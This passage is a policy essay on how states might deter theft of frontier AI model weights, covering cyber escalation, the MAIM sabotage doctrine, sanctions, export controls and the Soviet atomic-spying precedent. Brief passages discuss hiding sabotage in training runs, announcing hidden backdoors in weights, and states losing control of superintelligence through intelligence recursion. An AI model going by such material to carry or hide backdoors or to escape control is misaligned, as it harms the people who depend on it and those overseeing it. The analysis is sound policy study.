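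In an acute crisis the same tools can make war more likely, because cyber weapons work best by surprise and a government that already expects war is tempted to use them early. Healey and Jervis also warn that cyber conflict is intensifying over "increasingly existential issues", which could turn it into a cause of armed conflict. Nearly all the evidence of restraint comes from the years since 1991, which they regard as a period of relative peace. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) makes a similar point about the experiments, noting that great powers had not had a military crisis in the previous two decades and that researchers cannot easily reproduce one with American volunteers.

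### What a victim might think it had found

Hacking rarely escalates in calm conditions, but the theft of a frontier model could move a dispute out of them. Kurosaki argues that the thief takes a working capability. If the victim's government believes that its security depends on staying ahead, the theft harms it because it has lost its lead, even though its own copy still works.

The victim may also mistake the theft for something worse, a problem Ben Buchanan analysed in his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. The title refers to the security dilemma, an older idea in international relations in which one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another, which arms itself in response and makes both less safe.

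In Buchanan's version, a state that wants to be able to disrupt a rival's network in a crisis must break in well beforehand, explore the network and keep its access, and a state that only wants to spy does the same. A defender who finds the intruder can't see which purpose it has, and even an intruder who came to spy could later use the same access to do damage, so the defender has reason to assume the worst.

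The ambiguity between spying and preparing an attack is especially dangerous at an AI laboratory, because an intruder who can copy a model's weights may also be able to alter them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that training runs vary unpredictably even without errors, which can help an attacker hide sabotage. A developer that found foreign hackers close to its weights might therefore wonder whether it could trust its newest model. If its government was about to use that model for military planning, the government might treat the intrusion as preparation for an attack.

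The risk of escalation depends heavily on timing. A company that discovers in a quiet year that hackers copied a file and left eight months earlier has suffered a theft, but if it discovers hackers still inside its training cluster during a crisis over Taiwan, its government may have only days to decide what they intend. Thieves could reduce the danger by copying the file quickly and removing their tools, which would also make them harder to catch.

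### A theory of deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose the best-known theory of how AI could bring great powers into conflict. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their theory, which Delaney examines, is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name that recalls the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

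*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the fear that a state that alone had superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. The quickest route to superintelligence would be what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. The paper argues that rivals would sabotage such a project before it finished, and could probably succeed because data centres are large, fragile and easy to find. Knowing this, no state would make an open bid for dominance.

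Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to disable a project before it succeeds. The paper gives an example of an escalation ladder, simplified here and ordered from the mildest step to the most severe.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's messages, staff devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights; secretly spoiling training runs; making chips fail more often |
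| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants; deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres; threats to targets unrelated to AI |

The ladder puts weight theft above ordinary spying and on the same step as secret sabotage. This fits the argument that weights differ from other secrets, but the grouping is odd. Sabotaging a training run sets the victim back, whereas stealing the weights leaves the victim's project intact and gives the thief a model, so theft could speed up the race that MAIM aims to slow.

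### Whom the weights should be secured against

In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues argue against trying to protect weights from the most capable states. They want developers to be able to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and employees who might leak a model on principle. They write that keeping out a superpower could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign staff, including the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. They also argue that it would make MAIM more likely to escalate, because rivals could no longer see what a developer was doing.

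They consider publicly releasing a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction potentially far worse than a rival power stealing it, because terrorists could use a released model. But theft by a state also creates another place from which terrorists or a disaffected employee may be able to take the model. If several states steal it, its safety depends on the least careful of them.

One of their suggestions is that a company could announce that it has hidden backdoors in its weights, whether or not it has, so that a thief would have to worry that the model might harm whoever stole it. This could deter theft by lowering its value, without any threat of punishment. A state that wanted the model for its armed forces would have the most to fear from a backdoor, while one that wanted it for translating documents could accept the risk.

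Hendrycks and his colleagues class weight theft as a hostile act but expect superpowers to be able to commit it. One way to reconcile these positions is Delaney's point that a country that can still steal the weights has less need of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) similarly imply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of either disrupting their rivals or stealing their best models.

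If this is right, perfect security could be dangerous, and a government might do better to tolerate some theft. Delaney lists keeping data centre security below the highest level among the policies that would suit people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. Tolerating theft is a risky policy, however, because the stolen model might not calm the thief and could instead let it start an intelligence recursion of its own. A state without enough chips would also still be behind after the theft, and perhaps still afraid.

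### Objections about what states can see

MAIM works only if states can tell how close their rivals are to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, which are harder to see. Arnold's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Work may also be spread across many laboratories, and a breakthrough might come too fast for a rival to notice and respond.

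A state that overestimated its rival could attack a harmless project, while one that underestimated it could discover too late that it had lost the race. If each side knew that the other might attack out of fear, both would have a reason to attack first.

Arnold also argues that the spying MAIM relies on could itself cause escalation. He writes that there is "a fine line" between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to get there first. This is another case of the cybersecurity dilemma, because hackers found in a laboratory's network might be checking its progress, copying its model or preparing to sabotage it. MAIM depends on governments tolerating the first of these, but their defenders often could not tell which the hackers were doing.

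Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to add inspections and other verification to their spying, and think the threat of sabotage would give rivals a reason to agree. This reasonably answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but not Arnold's doubt that inspections could be ready in time. The AI tools that might inspect a data centre without revealing its secrets did not exist when he wrote.

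### Objections about red lines

Other critics say that MAIM has no clear red line, meaning a threshold that everyone knows will trigger a response. Computing power and automation grow gradually, unlike a nuclear strike, which is a single unmistakable event. Delaney notes that the United States could expand its projects in many small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the paper does name a red line, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the limit by shutting down the American power grid. A state could also make its limits known through talks or small acts of sabotage.

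An ambiguous limit may deter theft less well than more destructive acts. Everybody recognises a national blackout as a disaster, so an attacker can guess that it is over the limit. States have no such shared understanding about copying a file, which many regard as ordinary spying. The line that Hendrycks and Khoja name does not cover theft, although a thief that used the stolen model to begin a recursion would cross it.

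Critics also question whether the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state. A government that stopped its project because of the threat would lose roughly as much as if a rival wrecked it, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that continuing would require heavy spending on protection, which would slow the project and show rivals what the state intended.

Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months. He multiplies a 70% chance that China would expect to lose its power, a 60% chance that it would then resort to sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Treating these steps as largely independent is debatable, but the calculation shows how a plausible story can still be unlikely when each step has to hold.

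### Reducing the fear instead

If fear of being left behind drives states to extreme measures, a leading state could try to reassure them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They are not certain that such an overwhelming advantage is technically possible, but they worry that adversaries might believe it is and take extreme preventive action, even at some risk of nuclear war.

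The United States could try to reassure its rivals with public promises, rules that make American AI systems respect other countries' sovereignty, or assets held in escrow that it would forfeit if it broke its word. All three share the weakness that they must still bind the United States after it has become far more powerful. A government that planned to dominate its rivals would willingly make the same promises and wait. Even a sincere president cannot guarantee that the next one will keep them.

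Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which rivals are unsure whether dominance is possible and whether the United States is close to it and would use it. In that case, reassurance only has to make war look worse to them than waiting.

That may not be enough to prevent theft. Starting a war to stop a rival's AI project would be catastrophic for the state that started it, so a modest reduction in fear could dissuade a government from doing so. Stealing the rival's weights would do the state far less harm, and a moderately worried government might still think it a sensible precaution. In the first section's inequality, reassurance lowers only the part of V, the value of the weights, that comes from fear. The state would still want the model for its economy and its intelligence services.

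### How a fictional theft plays out

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes a theft of model weights in detail. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the field, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, trails it. China's leaders believe they can probably steal OpenBrain's weights only once, because the company will notice and tighten its security, so they have to choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one that may be harder to steal.

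In the story, they wait until February 2027 to steal a model called Agent-2. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network detects the unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The government puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing power into a well-protected zone. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan, but the theft does not lead directly to war.

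The scenario is a fictional forecast, so it is not evidence of what a president would do, but it helps identify what a forceful response depends on. OpenBrain discovers the theft as it happens, and everyone quickly knows who did it. In reality, victims of espionage often learn of it only months later. The fictional president also has no trade truce to protect. If the theft had been discovered late and the culprit had been in doubt, the same government might have done little beyond improving OpenBrain's security.

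Sabotaging the thief's data centres, as the story imagines, could stop it from using the copy, at least for a time, whereas sanctions or an indictment would punish the theft but leave the model running. The victim would have the strongest reason to do this in the first weeks, before the thief had the model working. But the thief's economy and armed forces might depend on those data centres, so it could see the attack as much graver than the theft.

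### What happened after the Soviet Union stole the bomb

The closest historical case is the Soviet theft of American nuclear secrets during and just after the Second World War. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of the American design. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

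Fuchs confessed in January 1950. A British court gave him the maximum sentence of 14 years, and he served about nine. His confession led the FBI to others in the United States. Harry Gold, who had carried Fuchs's information, received 30 years, and David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, received 15. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg were executed in June 1953. Theodore Hall, a young physicist who had also passed secrets from Los Alamos, never faced charges. The evidence against him came from deciphered Soviet messages, and the government did not want to reveal in court that American codebreakers had read them.

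Washington did much less to the Soviet Union itself. It made no military response, and it is hard to point to any penalty it imposed on Moscow for the theft. It was already restricting trade with the Soviet bloc for other reasons. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, but he was responding mainly to the Soviet test, and he announced the order on 31 January 1950, before Fuchs's arrest became public.

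Some Americans wanted to go further. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, suggested in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the idea, and the air force soon afterwards suspended a general who had advocated a preventive attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, had once proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though it did not do so.

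The American response to Soviet atomic spying is strong evidence that a great power can accept the theft of even a decisive weapon. The United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1950, so it would have been hard to find a better time for confrontation. But other circumstances discouraged a response. Most of the spying took place while the two countries were allies, and the Americans discovered Fuchs only after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb, when punishment could no longer keep it from getting one. A victim that discovered a theft of weights within days, before the thief had used the model, would have more to gain by acting.

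Stealing a model would also save more work than stealing atomic bomb designs did. The Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, which took years and a vast workforce. A thief with enough chips could run a stolen model almost at once. That would alarm the victim more, but also leave it less time to respond.

### Fear of escalation against fear of falling behind

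The first section's example can include both fears. Suppose the state's leaders also believe they face a 10% chance of a defeat that they would count as a $500 billion loss, and that having the model would remove this risk. The weights are then worth another $50 billion to them. With the same 50% chance of success, the expected gain after costs rises from $9 billion to $34 billion, and the threatened loss needed to deter the theft rises from $90 billion to $340 billion.

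Suppose instead that the leaders ignore sanctions and worry only about a war that would cost them $10 trillion. The victim still discovers the theft and traces it to the right state 40% of the time. The original theft stops being worthwhile if more than about 0.2% of traced thefts would lead to war. The threshold is about 0.9% for the state that fears defeat.

On these invented numbers, fear of war could deter a theft that no realistic sanction would. But this kind of deterrence is fragile, because it depends on whether leaders believe the chance of war is nearer one in a thousand or one in a hundred, a difference no intelligence service can measure. Leaders would probably rely on precedent instead, and conclude from the atomic case and the mild responses to later hacking that the danger is small.

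Waiting also carries risks that a simple comparison of theft and no theft can leave out. A government that believes its rival will soon have a decisive advantage may decide that stealing is less dangerous than being helpless later. It might also act early, before the developer improves its security. In *AI 2027*, China wants to wait for a better model but fears losing access. A warning that the United States will soon tighten security around its best models could therefore prompt an earlier attempt.

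A victim's threat of severe escalation against a nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out could harm the victim more than the theft did. Threats against weaker states are more believable. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A threat that might stop a small country from stealing weights may fail against China or Russia, which are also among the states best able to steal them.

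A government can also avoid a confrontation by not disclosing a theft. If it found that a rival had stolen its best model, it might keep the theft secret, warn the rival in private and speed up its own programme. This would give both sides the breathing space that the Lonergans describe, and spare the president from demands for a response. But other states considering a theft would not learn that the first thief had faced any consequences.

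## What a credible threat against weight theft would need

A threat can deter a state only if its leaders know about it and believe that the victim would carry it out. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have announced what it would do to a state that stole a frontier model's weights. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026 by Gil Gekker and his co-authors, calls on the United States to fill that gap and puts a national AI deterrence strategy first on its list of the most important tasks in AI security.

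### How the strategy came first

Researchers from RAND and Irregular, an AI security company, interviewed five experts and drew up about 60 possible projects. They held a workshop with 14 specialists, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, who added more projects and scored the importance of each from 1 to 5. Before averaging, the researchers converted the scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of the scoring guide, so one 5 counted as much as ten 4s. The deterrence strategy averaged 46.89, just ahead of sharing threat intelligence with AI companies, at 46.75.

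Participants could skip projects, but the votes can be inferred because only certain sets of scores produce these averages. The strategy's figures imply nine votes (four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2), and those for intelligence-sharing imply twelve (five 5s, six 4s and a 3). On the original scale, the strategy averages 4.0 and intelligence-sharing 4.3, so the strategy leads only because of the conversion. The ranking shows that several well-informed people consider a deterrence strategy vital, but participants disagreed about it more than about most projects.

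Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. The researchers calculated a cost-effectiveness score by dividing each project's importance by its effort and by the number of groups already working on the problem. The deterrence strategy scored 0.18 and missed the top ten, while an online library of security guidance scored 2.29.

Irregular sells security testing and auditing to AI companies and governments. Three of the authors work there, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. Its researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The deterrence strategy is not among the recommendations that they say could bring Irregular business, and RAND had reviewers without a financial interest check the paper. The AI industry's interest may matter more here. Half the workshop participants came from industry, and AI companies would benefit if the government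 promised to punish thieves, while exporters and taxpayers would bear much of the cost.

### A secret policy and a public statement

The strategy would have two parts. The first is a detailed, mostly classified internal policy to guide government departments in choosing a response to weight theft, sabotage or the coercion of an AI company's staff. The second is a short public statement, deliberately less specific, to influence foreign governments. Officials would write the internal policy first and base the public statement on it.

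Gekker and his co-authors suggest that independent researchers first work out which kinds of response suit which kinds of attack, list the legal powers the government already has, and study how rival states would interpret different threats. Senior officials from the White House, the intelligence agencies and the departments of State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense would then have to agree on a policy. When the paper appeared, no office was responsible for starting that process.

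Their best argument for acting early is that if Washington responds harshly to a theft without having warned anyone, it faces the full consequences of escalation and gets none of the deterrence that a warning might have provided.

American officials have come closest to such a warning over distillation. In its April 2026 memorandum, the White House promised to explore ways to hold copiers accountable, but IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that it did not name the legal powers the government would use. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and export-control listings would be "on the table" if covert distillation crossed into intellectual property theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. His threat covers companies rather than governments and does not commit Washington to act.

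Little changed in the autumn. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on distillation. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that in November officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, partly because this would avoid new restrictions that might anger Beijing. On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) was still urging Washington to treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national responsibility. The government may have a classified policy on weight theft, but a secret policy cannot influence a foreign state unless officials describe it to that state in private.

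### Why the victim may let the theft pass

Before a theft, a government wants its rivals to believe that it would punish them. Afterwards, punishment cannot undo the theft and may damage trade and talks that the government values. Economists call such a threat time-inconsistent, because the government benefits from making it but would be better off not carrying it out when the time comes. A thief who understands this will discount the threat.

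Suppose, with invented figures, that punishing the thief would cost the victim $10 billion in reprisals and lost trade, and that another theft would cost it $50 billion. If punishment lowered the chance of another theft from 50% to 40%, the expected saving would be $5 billion, so the victim would do better not to punish. If three states were considering a theft and punishment affected each of them this much, the expected saving would be $15 billion and punishment would be worthwhile. But the victim would bear the costs at once, while the savings would come later, perhaps under another president.

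Relations between the United States and China fit this pattern. Under their October 2025 agreement, Washington refrained from imposing 100% tariffs on Chinese goods and Beijing held off on requiring export licences for rare-earth minerals and magnets, according to Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025). Within weeks, there were reports that Washington had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security. In September 2026 the two presidents extended the truce into January 2027. A theft discovered that December would therefore have presented the White House with the same choice between imposing sanctions and protecting the truce.

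Governments can also trade away sanctions already in force. KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reports that President Trump waived sanctions on Russia in October 2026 after a diesel deal with President Putin. A state planning a theft could reasonably expect to negotiate its way out of a penalty within a year or two.

### What could keep punishment worthwhile

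Congress could write the penalty into law before any theft, so that it applied unless the president waived it. The president would have to issue the waiver openly and explain why, which is harder than quietly doing nothing. The 2023 law on trade-secret theft, which the State Department used against the Chinese start-up Zhisuan, works partly this way. It requires the president to impose at least five penalties from a list on any company he names to Congress as a serious offender, unless he grants a waiver. But he chooses whom to name, and the department did not use the law until three years after it passed.

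A stronger law would also remove the president's discretion over whether to impose a penalty, for instance by making it follow automatically from a finding by the intelligence agencies. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, still before Congress, does not go that far. A fixed penalty would, however, leave the government unable to offer sanctions relief in return for better behaviour. One solution would be for the penalty to expire after a set period, perhaps two years, by which time newer models would probably have overtaken the stolen one.

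Promises between allies could make a response both more painful and more likely. A company that cannot buy American chipmaking equipment may turn to Dutch and Japanese companies, which make much of the machinery for producing advanced chips. If several governments had promised to act together, each would lose face by backing out, and the thief would have to spread its reprisals among them. But some allies would want to see proof, and having to agree could delay everyone. Maldonado notes in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that existing law provides no diplomatic framework for a joint response even to distillation.

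The most promising way to make the threat credible is to choose responses that limit what the thief can do with the copy. The victim benefits from these even if they deter no one later, so it still wants to impose them after the theft. American officials seem readier to risk Beijing's anger for protection than for punishment, though the evidence is only two measures. In October 2026, while the truce was in force, the Treasury proposed wider limits on American investment in Chinese AI. On 16 November, two days before a summit in Shenzhen that both presidents were expected to attend, the government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. It imposed no penalties for distillation during the same period. The investment rule also carried out a law that Congress had passed in December 2025, which suggests that a statute can keep a measure going through a truce.

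These limits would affect some uses of a stolen model much more than others. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that holding the weights is necessary but not sufficient, and cites Moonshot's advice to run its Kimi K3 model on 64 or more specialised chips. Almost any government could find 64 chips for its intelligence analysts, but serving a whole economy or speeding up AI research would take far more. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74% and China's at 14%. Further restrictions could slow the larger uses in China, though companies there have repeatedly got round earlier ones.

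The restrictions also cannot work as a threat if they apply whether or not a state steals the weights. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing some chip sales to Chinese companies case by case instead of presuming refusal, and it could have told Beijing that those sales depended on China not stealing American weights. Restrictions imposed in advance make a stolen model less useful, but they leave Washington less to withhold after a theft.

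### The responses compared

The table uses the United States as the victim because the companies with the most to lose are American. Its last column shows whether a response mainly raises the chance of punishment (r in the first section's inequality) or the loss that punishment causes (L).

| Response | Who orders it | Cost to the target | Cost to the United States | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
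| Criminal charges | Justice Department, through a grand jury | Named people cannot travel safely | Prosecutors reveal some evidence | Raises r; L stays small |
| Expelling diplomats | President, through the State Department | Fewer spies with diplomatic cover | The other side expels Americans | Raises r; L stays small |
| Export-control listing | A committee led by the Commerce Department | Listed companies lose legal access to American technology | Lost sales and possible reprisals | Raises L for companies, hardly for a spy agency |
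| Financial sanctions | President, with the Treasury and State departments | Frozen assets; foreign banks and suppliers keep away | China may withhold critical minerals | Raises L greatly if they hit major companies, but r is low |
| Limits on chips and remote computing | Commerce Department, ideally with allies | Less use of the stolen model | Lost sales for chip and cloud companies | Raises L, with a fairly high r |
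| Covert cyber operation | President, through Cyber Command or the CIA | Damaged servers, perhaps a deleted copy | Loss of secret access; risk of escalation | May raise L most, but other states may never hear of it |

Threats of criminal charges and expulsions are believable because the victim risks little by carrying them out, and they are weak for the same reason. The victim could still promise them as the minimum response to every theft, which would show other states that it had noticed.

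An export-control listing needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company acts against American security, according to Just Security, so officials could use it soon after a theft. But listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to avoid the restrictions. A Commerce Department rule was meant to close that gap by covering any company at least half-owned by a listed one, but the department suspended it until November 2026 as part of the trade truce. Washington had therefore traded away some of the listing's force, as well as some decisions to list companies.

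The article proposes a new emergency order authorizing sanctions for the misappropriation of frontier AI. The existing order on hacking covers theft for commercial advantage, which might not clearly include theft for military use. A new order could also let the government take intermediate steps before freezing assets, such as barring American cloud companies from supplying a named laboratory with computing power for training. The most severe step would expose foreign cloud companies to sanctions if they kept serving the laboratory.

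China's most effective reprisal would probably be to restrict critical minerals, since the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Maldonado adds that sanctions may do little to deter a state-backed copying effort if the companies come to accept them as a normal part of doing business.

The article recommends escalating in phases, with clear conditions for easing the pressure at each one. This approach suits distillation, which goes on for months and which a company can stop, better than it suits weight theft. A thief has the whole model from the first day, and each phase gives it more time to use the copy. After a theft, the victim would do better to limit the thief's computing power at once and leave the slower penalties for later.

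A covert operation to wreck the servers that hold the copy would hurt the thief, but it may not deter other governments if they think the theft went unpunished. Officials could tell selected governments privately what they had done, though they would risk a leak. The operation may also be unlawful if copying the weights broke no international rule.

### How clearly to draw the line

Gekker and his co-authors want the government to be both believable and flexible, but these aims conflict. A precise public commitment makes retreat embarrassing, which helps persuade a thief that punishment will follow. It also commits the government to a response that may not fit the circumstances. In 2012 President Obama said the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. After a sarin attack killed hundreds near Damascus the following year, he put off military strikes and accepted a deal to remove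 Syria's declared stockpile. Critics said he had damaged the credibility of American threats, while defenders said the threat had produced the deal.

A clear line can also show a rival how far it may go. If Washington forbade only the copying of a complete set of weights, a foreign service might steal a company's training methods instead, or keep distilling its models. If Washington forbade every intrusion into an AI company, it would soon face a minor breach it did not want to punish, and its inaction would weaken the whole threat.

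The two demands conflict less if the statement is precise about the act and vague about the response. The United States could say that it will hold a government responsible if its agencies, or people working for them, copy the weights of a closed frontier model, and promise some public penalty every time while leaving the maximum open. The guaranteed minimum raises the chance of a response, and the unstated maximum lets a nervous government imagine something worse. This works only if Washington imposes the minimum on the first thief, even during trade talks.

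### Acting when the accused denies it

Gekker and his co-authors think the US government usually traces major intrusions successfully but finds it harder to prove its case in public. They think a strategy must settle in advance how the government will act when the accused state denies responsibility. The government may never act if it waits for proof that everyone accepts, but if it relies on secret evidence, it may punish the wrong state, and honest allies may doubt it even when it is right.

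One solution is to require less certainty for responses that the government can undo. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, a defender must be 75% sure of a suspect's guilt if the extra harm from punishing an innocent state instead of a guilty one is four times the benefit of punishing a guilty one. If the defender can reverse the measure quickly and so halve that extra harm without losing the benefit, 50% is enough. A temporary halt to chip licences would then need less evidence than sanctions on a major bank, and sabotage would need the most. The government could fix these thresholds in its classified policy in advance, because during a crisis some officials might have reasons to want more or less proof.

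Intelligence agencies could also show their evidence to a few allied governments before any public accusation. An accusation backed by several agencies would be harder to dismiss, but sharing the evidence with more people makes it more likely that the thief will learn how it was collected.

### Whether a threat advertises the target

A public statement that weights are vital to national security might make a rival want them more. The rival might also infer that the owners cannot protect them, since governments rarely threaten retaliation over something nobody can steal. Gekker and his co-authors accept this risk and point out that deterrence in other fields also carries it.

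For frontier models in general, the risk is probably small because their value and possible vulnerability are already discussed publicly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes closed models as attractive targets for nation-states and raises doubts about their security. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai have written that Washington is drawing AI into its military and intelligence systems. A short statement about weights would tell such readers little new. Naming an unreleased model or the site that held it would be much riskier, and the statement doesn't need to do either.

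Poor security can also undermine the threat, because a rival may doubt that a country would risk a trade war over weights it leaves in the hands of companies with ordinary corporate defences. This lends some support to Feldman and colleagues' demand that the government take responsibility for the laboratories. Better defences would make theft less likely to succeed and would also show that the victim values the weights as much as it says.

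### Can a state that spies forbid this kind of spying?

American intelligence agencies steal foreign secrets on a large scale, including from companies. In 2014, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described how the NSA had broken into the servers of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and obtained source code for some of its products. If China took an American model for its own intelligence services, Beijing could say it had only done what the NSA did to Huawei. The dispute about distillation already involves a similar charge of hypocrisy, because American AI companies trained their own models on material from the internet, often without permission.

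Hypocrisy matters little to the thief, which cares whether it will be punished, not whether the punishment is fair. It matters more to the allies and other states whose help would make the punishment hurt, because they may be unwilling to give up trade with China to defend a rule that the United States breaks itself.

One option is a rule that forbids only the copying of frontier weights and leaves other spying alone, much as the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi covered only theft for commercial advantage. Washington would then have to refrain from copying Chinese weights. It could still read a laboratory's emails or recruit its staff to find out how far a rival had got, so it would keep most of what it wants from spying on AI projects.

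China now has a reason to want such a rule. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and to allow restrictions on the use abroad of language models it considers "world-leading". *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. Both countries would then have weights to keep from each other. The Straits Times reports that when American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against real intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment. Copying a closed model's weights would be a much clearer case of such theft than distillation.

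It is doubtful that Beijing would keep the bargain. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US congressional commission that he now heard less optimism that ideology would restrain Chinese hacking, and that the Communist Party seemed to regard hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology. Neither government could check what the other's intelligence service held on its computers. Each side would be most tempted to cheat when it believed the other was close to a decisive advance, which is also when a theft would do the most damage.
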